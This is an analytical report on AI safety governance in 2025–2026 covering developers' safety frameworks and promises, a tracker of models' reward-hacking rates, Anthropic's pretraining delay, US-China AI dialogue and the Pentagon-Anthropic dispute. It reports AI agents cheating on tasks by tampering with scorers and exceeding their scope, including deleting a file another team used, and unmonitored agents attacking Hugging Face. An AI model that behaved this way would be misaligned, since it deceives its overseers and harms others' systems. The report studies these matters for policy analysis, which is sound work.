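The two promises that involve delay apply when Anthropic is far ahead or when all its rivals are careful. Neither condition describes the industry well in 2026, when the leaders are a few months apart and their precautions vary. One careless competitor at the frontier is enough to cancel the second promise. That usually leaves only the third promise, which is the weakest. Anthropic does say it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances. If it goes ahead largely on the grounds that others already pose similar risks, the board and the trust must both approve.

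OpenAI's clause works in the other direction, allowing the company to relax its requirements. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly admit the adjustment, check that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune reported that critics were unimpressed, including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the whole framework, most of which dates from 2023. The Governance Framework has no such adjustment clause.

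Google DeepMind's version is broader. In February 2025 it wrote that some precautions do society little good unless all relevant developers take them, and that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted similar measures. Meta reached a similar position less directly. In its first framework, it considered whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a capability that people could already get elsewhere might not count.

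There is a sound argument behind these clauses. If terrorists can download an equally capable model from someone else, a developer prevents little by refusing to help them. The argument is much weaker for loss of control, because a developer's badly trained model remains dangerous however its rivals train theirs. It also doesn't excuse poor security. The clauses would do less harm if they applied only to dangers that a rival's release had already made unavoidable.

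They also require each developer to know what the others are doing. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which of its three scenarios it is in. A company in doubt can assume that its competitors' safeguards are weak and relax its own, and its competitors can do the same.

### The record on earlier promises

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. METR counts twelve published policies, so 60 per cent of the companies kept the first promise in full. IBM only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung wrote a framework for on-device AI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the remaining six: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation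 Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai).

All three Chinese signatories are on that list, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba never signed, so there is little to compare with the American frameworks. Chinese developers may still take precautions, since a company can test its models without publishing a policy, but outsiders cannot hold a company to thresholds that it has not published.

Publishing a safety policy was the easier half of the Seoul pledge. Anthropic counts as having done so, and its policy is among the most detailed. But since February it has no longer promised unconditionally to stop if its safeguards fall short, which is hard to reconcile with the other half of what it agreed to.

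An earlier set of promises had similar results. In 2023 leading developers made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, on matters such as testing, security and labelling AI-generated content. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored sixteen companies against a detailed rubric, using their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over 50 per cent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

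The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index, using a panel of experts who review evidence on risk assessment, governance, openness and other subjects. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba received a D or slightly lower. No company got above a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people. The institute campaigns about the danger of losing that control, so a panel with other concerns might have weighted the subjects differently, though probably not enough to rank the bottom five companies above the top three.

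Developers divided more clearly over the EU's Code of Practice. When the European Commission published the list of signatories in August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed the whole code. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It objected to other parts of the code, including those on copyright, so its partial signature is still evidence of agreement on safety. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

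These scores mostly measure disclosure, so a company that publishes a good policy and neglects it will outscore a careful one that publishes nothing. The zeros for protecting model weights are hard to interpret, because a sensible company keeps some of its defences secret and a researcher relying on public documents can't distinguish secrecy from neglect. High scores are no more reliable. OpenAI scored best on the 2023 pledges, and within a year of that study its unmonitored agents were attacking Hugging Face. Disclosure still has some value, because without it nobody could have noticed that Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause.

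### How often the models cheat

Another approach is to ignore the documents and test the models. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its own safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, or cheating to complete a task, for example by tampering with the program that scores it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the method. Each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and each variant is run five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free some space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

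| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

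The four open-weight models in the test, from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot, cheated in 16.6 to 44.1 per cent of runs, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

Cheating rates can differ widely between models from the same company, so the table shouldn't be read as a ranking of how much each company cares about cheating. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, though Google built both under the same leaders. Anthropic's Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. Something other than the company's general priorities must explain those gaps, perhaps the model's age or size, the tasks it trained on, or a technique its developers had only just worked out. The same factors could explain much of the difference between companies, so a developer whose models cheat often may care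 a great deal about cheating but not yet know how to prevent it.

Small gaps between models mean little. The plausible range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so its true rate could be close to that of Astra or of Neon. The ranking also changes with the test. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting hidden instructions planted in the material they read. The results also depend on how cheating is defined. Britain's AISI counts only actions that break an explicit rule or go beyond the permitted scope, and it uses another AI model to spot them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that this monitor may miss some, so the figures are minimums.

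Gray Swan pays for its own public tests, but it also sells private evaluations to some of the developers it ranks. It publishes the data, so others can check the results. The results are most useful for following one developer over time. If Google's next small, cheap model cheated as rarely as its best one, that would be some evidence that the company had made honesty a requirement across its products.

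### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's delay of its next model is the largest recent sacrifice a developer has made for safety without an incident forcing it. On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the model's pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. Amodei wanted the time mainly to make the model's weights more secure and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches its developers' intentions. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he said no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if it had to.

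Six weeks is a substantial part of Anthropic's lead over its competitors. Amodei said American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic did better here than its policy, since none of its three conditional promises clearly required the delay.

Anthropic has also paused some model launches, and embedded evaluators have begun work at the company, as Amodei promised in September. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei calls this experiment a small first step towards a speed limit on self-improvement.

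One commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) LessWrong post of the announcement, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, wondered whether the delay was real or Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and needed its computers for the next stage of work on them. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a false claim. The embedded evaluators could answer the question more reliably if Anthropic let them compare its earlier training schedule with what it did. Mowshowitz (2026) raises a more basic objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks even Anthropic's best practices are "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence, so persuading rivals to copy them would not be enough.

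Among Anthropic's rivals, OpenAI has the most similar record, though it paused months earlier, in August, after a break-in and a model that seemed to be crossing its highest threshold. Anthropic acted before anything had gone wrong. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a proposal that OpenAI published on the day of Amodei's essay. The company said that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models had put it at a competitive disadvantage. It called for common thresholds, at each of which every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further, but it did not offer to match Anthropic's six weeks. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI did not say where the first threshold should be or what evidence would be enough to pass.

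## Do governments want the same things?

OpenAI's shared checks and Amodei's outside inspections would be much easier to arrange if governments required them. Whether a government would require them depends on its safety priorities, and every major government also wants AI to make its country richer or stronger.

### What each government puts first

The Trump administration's first priority is to win the AI race, as the title of its July 2025 plan, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, shows. The plan called for faster innovation, more data centres and electricity, and American leadership abroad. It also asked CAISI to test frontier models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, describes an executive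 order Trump signed in June 2026 that went a little further. The order requires federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. It concentrates on cybersecurity and rejects compulsory licences. The administration worries most about enemies and criminals misusing AI.

The Chinese government wants AI throughout the economy. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set adoption targets for AI agents and smart devices of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. A month earlier, the government had published an action plan for global AI governance that offered poorer countries help with building and using AI.

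Chinese AI safety rules began largely as controls on information. Providers whose services could sway public opinion must file their algorithms and security assessments with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Later documents address longer-term risks. In September 2025 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, listed loss of control as a danger in the second version of its AI safety framework. In November 2026 the economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026).

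The EU has put more of its priorities into law than the others. Its AI Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights, so it covers everyday harms, such as unfair hiring software, as well as catastrophes. But the European Commission also worries about falling behind. Its *AI Continent Action Plan* of April 2025 promised very large data centres for training models, and in November 2025 it proposed postponing the act's rules for high-risk uses, some of them by more than a year. The proposal left the main duties of frontier developers in place.

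Britain's emphasis has moved twice. The *AI Opportunities Action Plan* of January 2025 was mostly about economic growth and better public services. The following month, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would concentrate on crime and national security instead of bias or free speech. By November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was warning that AI might soon improve itself without human direction.

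India has no leading AI developer and sees AI safety differently from countries that have one. GCSP observes that India and many poorer countries are mainly concerned with who will have access to frontier models, and on what terms. India's November 2025 guidelines are voluntary, and one of their seven principles is "innovation over restraint". To the Indian government, Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos can look like a foreign company deciding which countries may use it to defend themselves.

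### Would a slowdown preserve the American lead?

China's foreign ministry rejected Amodei's essay. The main Chinese objection to calls to slow AI development is that a slowdown would preserve American dominance. Amodei's plan gave Beijing some reason to think so, because China would be joining an arrangement its democratic rivals had already designed.

The objection holds for some kinds of slowdown but not others. Suppose Chinese models are six months behind, and every developer in both countries agrees to work at half speed. The difference in capability stays the same, but China now needs twelve months to reach today's US level. A ceiling on capability would instead let China catch up, because its developers could continue at full speed until they reached it. A speed limit that applied only to the most advanced models could also help China catch up. A Chinese official could therefore oppose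 an equal speed limit and still support a ceiling, without being any less worried about safety.

American chip policy makes the suspicion easier to hold. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted American laboratories to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He may be right about the cyberattacks. But a Chinese official who hears another American call for a joint slowdown while Bessent calls for a permanent lead will probably give more weight to Bessent, because he is in government.

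Chinese developers also have a positive reason to carry on, because cheap, open models let more people benefit. Z.ai's paper on an early model, GLM-130B, presented wider inclusion as a defence against harm and an alternative to restricting access, according to *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). Whatever its effect on safety, openness helps China's diplomacy. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. China would lose some of that goodwill, as well as some revenue, if it slowed down, and Chinese refusals to do so continued into December 2026.

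### China's warnings about loss of control

Chinese leaders still express concern about AI's risks. During his visit to Washington in September 2026, Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Xi repeated the point in Shenzhen. He asked for closer coordination to guard against AI's security risks and to keep it "always" under human control, according to the official Chinese account in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

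"Human control" could mean that people can correct AI systems, that weapons fire only when ordered to, or that the Communist Party has authority over the companies that build AI. Xi would worry about losing any of these, so the phrase alone is weak evidence that he shares Amodei's fears.

*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay published in November by *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, is much more explicit. It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to a LessWrong post, *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

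The party wouldn't usually let its main theoretical journal describe a danger that officials were supposed to ignore, though an essay there is not a policy. Most likely, at least part of the leadership takes loss of control seriously and still refuses to slow down. Many Americans combine the same views, as Dylan Moore did when he signed the employees' petition.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

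The two governments had been moving towards talks for months. According to GCSP, Bessent told CNBC in May 2026 that they would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. On 21 September, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that American and Chinese teams had discussed AI alongside trade shortly before Xi's visit to Washington.

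At the end of the visit, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI and a communication channel for incidents. They published separate texts, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes them.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
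| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The texts are otherwise nearly identical, which suggests that officials negotiated the wording together and each side then put in its own name for the technology. The White House said the leaders had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). If so, the Chinese government broke that agreement within a day. The announcement by its state news agency, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), used "artificial intelligence" throughout.

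The difference matters because Trump uses "superintelligence" for AI in general, while most researchers use it for systems far more capable than people. An American official could later argue that an "SI incident" had to involve a very advanced system, while a Chinese official could count any serious accident with an ordinary one.

A definition of "incident" would help more than a common name. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face might also have reached computers in China. The September texts don't establish whether Washington would have had to tell Beijing about the attack, how soon, or whether that duty would depend on the attack reaching China. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that the public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

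GCSP suggests a definition of a reportable incident that the US and Chinese governments could both use. It would cover stolen model weights, harmful cyberattacks by autonomous systems, failed biological safeguards and significant loss of control, with about 72 hours to report. Both countries already have domestic precedents. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, and Chinese frameworks call for rapid reporting of serious ones.

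### What happened in November

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the upcoming Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

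The leaders met on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI, an extension of the 2024 agreement between Xi and Joe Biden on nuclear weapons. Xi called for coordination on AI's security risks, and Trump for cooperation on "super intelligence". They also agreed to draw up an action plan for relations as a whole.

The meeting produced less on civilian AI than Bessent had led people to expect. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement to establish minimum guardrails. Neither Xiong's account nor Bessent's remarks in AsiaOne mention such an agreement, a separate session of the officials' dialogue, an exchange of testing methods or a working incident channel. Officials may have met privately, so it is unclear whether the promised November round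 took place. On the same day, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Still, a modest channel is worth having. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that some experts valued the working groups because they could keep problems from escalating. A government that gets a prompt warning about runaway agents is less likely to mistake them for a deliberate attack. This requires a staffed phone line and enough trust to believe the caller, but not agreement about how fast AI should develop.

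### Who signed at the summits

International summits on AI have produced a declaration almost every year since 2023. The signatories have changed with the subject and with the US administration.

| Summit | United States | China | Britain | EU | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | Signed | Did not sign | Signed | Signed | Signed |
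| Paris, February 2025 | Declined | Signed | Declined | Signed | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |

The Bletchley Declaration covered privacy and fairness, but it also acknowledged that misuse or loss of control could cause catastrophic harm. China's signature was the summit's main diplomatic success, but China did not sign the Seoul statement six months later, which shows that the success was fragile.

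Britain and the United States both refused to sign the declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI proposed by the hosts of the Paris summit, but for nearly opposite reasons. Britain complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little to address national security. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit that the future of AI "will not be won by hand-wringing about safety". Counting signatures can therefore make governments seem to agree more, or less, than they do.

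More than eighty countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration. It emphasised wide access and relied on voluntary measures, so signing it committed governments to very little. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the same summit that the Trump administration rejected global governance of AI, but his government could sign the declaration because it contained nothing he would have considered governance.

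Britain is now seeking a firmer agreement. On 30 November 2026, Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

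The G20 is a good forum, since the United States, China, the EU and India are all members. Human oversight should be the easiest part to agree on, because Xi repeatedly asks for it and Bessent says Trump accepts it for major military decisions. Beneficial use should appeal to India. Independent checks will be harder. The six American companies promised outside audits in the White House accord, but they made that promise to their own president, and neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to let foreigners judge whether its companies keep their promises.

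Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham has also chosen to seek international principles before a dedicated British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. This avoids binding British companies before anyone else is bound. But it means Britain will be asking other countries to accept duties it has not yet written into its own law. The United States can also easily sign a general statement of principles and change nothing.

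### What American and Chinese documents have in common

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for agreement in what China and the United States each tell their own people, leaving out international declarations. In April 2024 they collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including laws, standards, government orders, company white papers and technical reports on new models. Researchers fluent in both languages read them line by line and extracted 430 passages about particular risks or ways of governing AI. Two of the researchers then separately judged how far the two countries' views overlapped on each topic, and resolved any differences between their judgments by discussion.

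| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Poor robustness; bias; models that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; labelling AI-generated content; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
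| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on inputs; liability; pilots and testbeds |

The two countries agreed more about the risks than about how to address them. For example, both worried that users know too little about the systems they deal with, but their positions on what developers should have to disclose had little in common.

The two countries also sometimes named the same risk but understood it differently. Documents from both mentioned chemical weapons, but a Chinese state think tank tested models for "hazardous chemicals" as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography, while the Americans asked how much a model added to what a weapon-maker could already do. TC260 mentioned chemical and biological weapons in one draft of a safety standard but removed the mention from a later one. Chinese documents also mentioned self-replication and escape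 from human oversight, but far less often than American ones did.

The study relied on the researchers' judgement to classify passages and did not measure how consistently different readers would classify them. More than four-fifths of the American passages came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump later cancelled. China has also changed since April 2024. TC260's later framework and the *Qiushi* essay both discuss loss of control, so a new comparison would probably find the Chinese side more worried about it than before and the American government less worried.

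### Do the powers agree only on catastrophe?

GCSP's article claims that the major powers agree on AI's most catastrophic risks and on almost nothing else. It lists four: cyberattacks on vital systems, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators cannot control. The EU's Code of Practice has essentially the same list, which lends the claim some support. GCSP also sees agreement on testing models before release, reporting incidents, and using training computation to decide which models need the most attention.

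In the 2024 documents, agreement was strongest on ordinary matters such as reliability and transparency, and only moderate on dangerous capabilities. Governments may have moved closer on catastrophe since then, but it is still too strong to say they agree on "almost nothing else". Both countries want AI products to work properly and AI-generated content to be labeled. These subjects get less attention because discussing them doesn't require a summit.

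The four catastrophic risks also have unequal support:

- **Biological and chemical weapons** have the most. Neither Washington nor Beijing gains if a terrorist can design a pathogen, and Bessent's proposed protocol was aimed at exactly this kind of actor.
- **Cyberattacks** unite the two governments against criminals, but each also suspects the other. Bessent used Chinese hacking as a reason for America to stay ahead.
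- **Manipulation** has much less support than GCSP suggests. Siddiqui and colleagues found limited recognition of it in China, and Trump's 2025 action plan wanted references to misinformation removed from federal guidance on AI risk.
- **Loss of control** worries Xi and Burnham more openly than it worries Trump. GCSP includes it under the heading of risks "nobody disputes", then calls it the most debated of the four.

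Governments also agree only roughly on which models to watch. GCSP reports that South Korea, TC260 and a draft American bill all use a threshold near 10²⁶ calculations in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks at 10²⁵, a tenth as many, so a model between the two thresholds could need special scrutiny in the EU but not in the United States.

GCSP's claim is most convincing for precautions that require little sacrifice from a government. Keeping a pathogen design away from terrorists does not slow a country's AI industry much, and America and China can each do it without fearing that the other will take advantage. Precautions against loss of control may require slower development, and the two governments have much less in common there. Trump does not want rules that restrain American companies, and Beijing does not want a slowdown that leaves it in second place.

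## Does military use divide the actors?

A government that accepts limits on its armed forces' use of AI gives up some military strength, and people who agree about most other dangers can disagree about such limits. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision to treat Anthropic as a risk to national security after the company restricted military uses of its models. Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and President Trump signed the same accord on AI safety.

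A developer may regard a model's refusal as a safeguard, while a commander who needs an answer regards it as a fault in the equipment. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using Anthropic's ordinary commercial model, which refused some of the agency's prompts. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem, and nothing suggests that the agency was unhappy with the result. Government lawyers still cited the episode repeatedly in their case against the company.

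### What each side wanted

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for this work were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks its targets without a human decision. These limits were only contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the military used its models.

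In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave a different reason for each exception. (The Trump administration calls the defence department the Department of War.) He thought that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence but that current models were too unreliable to control them, and he offered to help with research to improve them. He rejected mass domestic surveillance on principle. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture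 of anyone's life. Better models might therefore settle the dispute about weapons, which is largely about facts, but they would worsen the dispute about surveillance, which is about values.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the Maryland radio station WFMD. If that is true, Anthropic's exceptions would not have stopped anything the Pentagon planned to do. But Parnell and Amodei may have meant different things by surveillance, because Amodei was worried about practices that are still legal.

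They also disagreed about who should decide how the military uses AI. Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that their concerns were "understandable", but that the Pentagon had other suppliers and would never give them a veto over it. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later wrote that control of the military belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", as MeriTalk reported. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. He objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then cannot be sure what the system will do.

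Thayer has a point, because elected officials and courts decide what is lawful, while a company writes its own terms of use and can revise them. Amodei's best answer is that the law has not caught up with what AI can do, so some lawful uses are ones that legislators never considered. This is a good argument for a new law, but a weaker one for leaving the decision to Anthropic until then.

### What the government did

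On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Amodei said the government had never before applied to an American company. Hegseth also warned that he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei observed that, in making both threats, Hegseth was treating the company as a danger and its product as indispensable.

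Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at 3.47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. The formal letter that arrived on 4 March was narrower. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it covered only the use of Claude in work under Pentagon contracts.

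Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts reached opposite conclusions. In San Francisco on 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The government's only justification for its three actions was a four-page memorandum written after two of them. Its lawyers had backed away from the claim that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery, and they conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin also noted that officials were still talking to Anthropic about using Mythos. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she struck down one designation and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

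The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had raised the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. Katsas also thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from doing national security work, Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

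Both sides based their positions on the model's unpredictability. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas called the model "still unpredictable" and his colleague Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box". Anthropic refused to let Claude run autonomous weapons for much the same reason. But unpredictability is a poor reason to exclude one supplier, because every frontier model is unpredictable. The judges' stronger argument was about whether the government could trust a vendor that had openly said it would not support certain missions.

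For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own work, but other agencies can buy it and contractors can use it outside Pentagon work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists it as ongoing as of November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that had favoured the government.

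### The terms that rivals accepted

OpenAI, Google and xAI all accepted broader terms. Axios reported in February that xAI had agreed to "all lawful use" of its Grok model on classified systems. OpenAI announced a deal on the day Trump banned Anthropic. It named mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons as red lines, but its contract allowed "all lawful purposes". The weapons clause excluded autonomous use only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and, for many systems, a review by senior officials, but it does not forbid autonomous weapons.

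After criticism, OpenAI added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said it would run its models only in the cloud, with its own safeguards and security-cleared staff involved. These arrangements gave OpenAI a practical check that Anthropic's contract had lacked.

In April The Information reported that Google had agreed to let the government use its AI in classified work for "any lawful government purpose". The reported contract discouraged mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto lawful operations. OpenAI and Google named nearly the same dangers as Anthropic but left more of the final decision to the government.

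OpenAI and Google had both been moving towards military work before Hegseth made any threats. OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its policies in January 2024, and in February 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Some of their employees would have preferred a firmer line, and in March 2026 a group from both companies filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities.

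### Did Anthropic's limits survive?

The two exceptions still apply to Claude. Anthropic refuses both uses, though it says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Its refusal has done much less to prevent the uses themselves, because the Pentagon can turn to three other frontier developers. If all four developers had insisted on the same two exceptions, Hegseth would have had to accept them, use weaker models or compel a company to cooperate.

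The government never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether the Act lets it force a developer to remove a safeguard. Developers can currently refuse a government contract, but they may have to comply with an order under the Act.

Scientific American asked whether a company founded to prevent an AI catastrophe could keep its ethical limits once its models were running inside classified networks. Anthropic's arrangement was not encouraging, because the company could not have detected a violation. A developer that wants more effective limits needs some way to check compliance, such as placing staff with security clearances on site, but a government that objects to contractual limits would likely object to inspectors too.

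The September ruling also matters for safety measures unrelated to weapons. A developer that finds a serious fault in a model may want to restrict it or switch it off, but Katsas treated an unexpected shutdown as a danger in itself. Anthropic argues that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A company with large defence contracts now has a reason to hesitate before adding a restriction, even one its engineers consider necessary.

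### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

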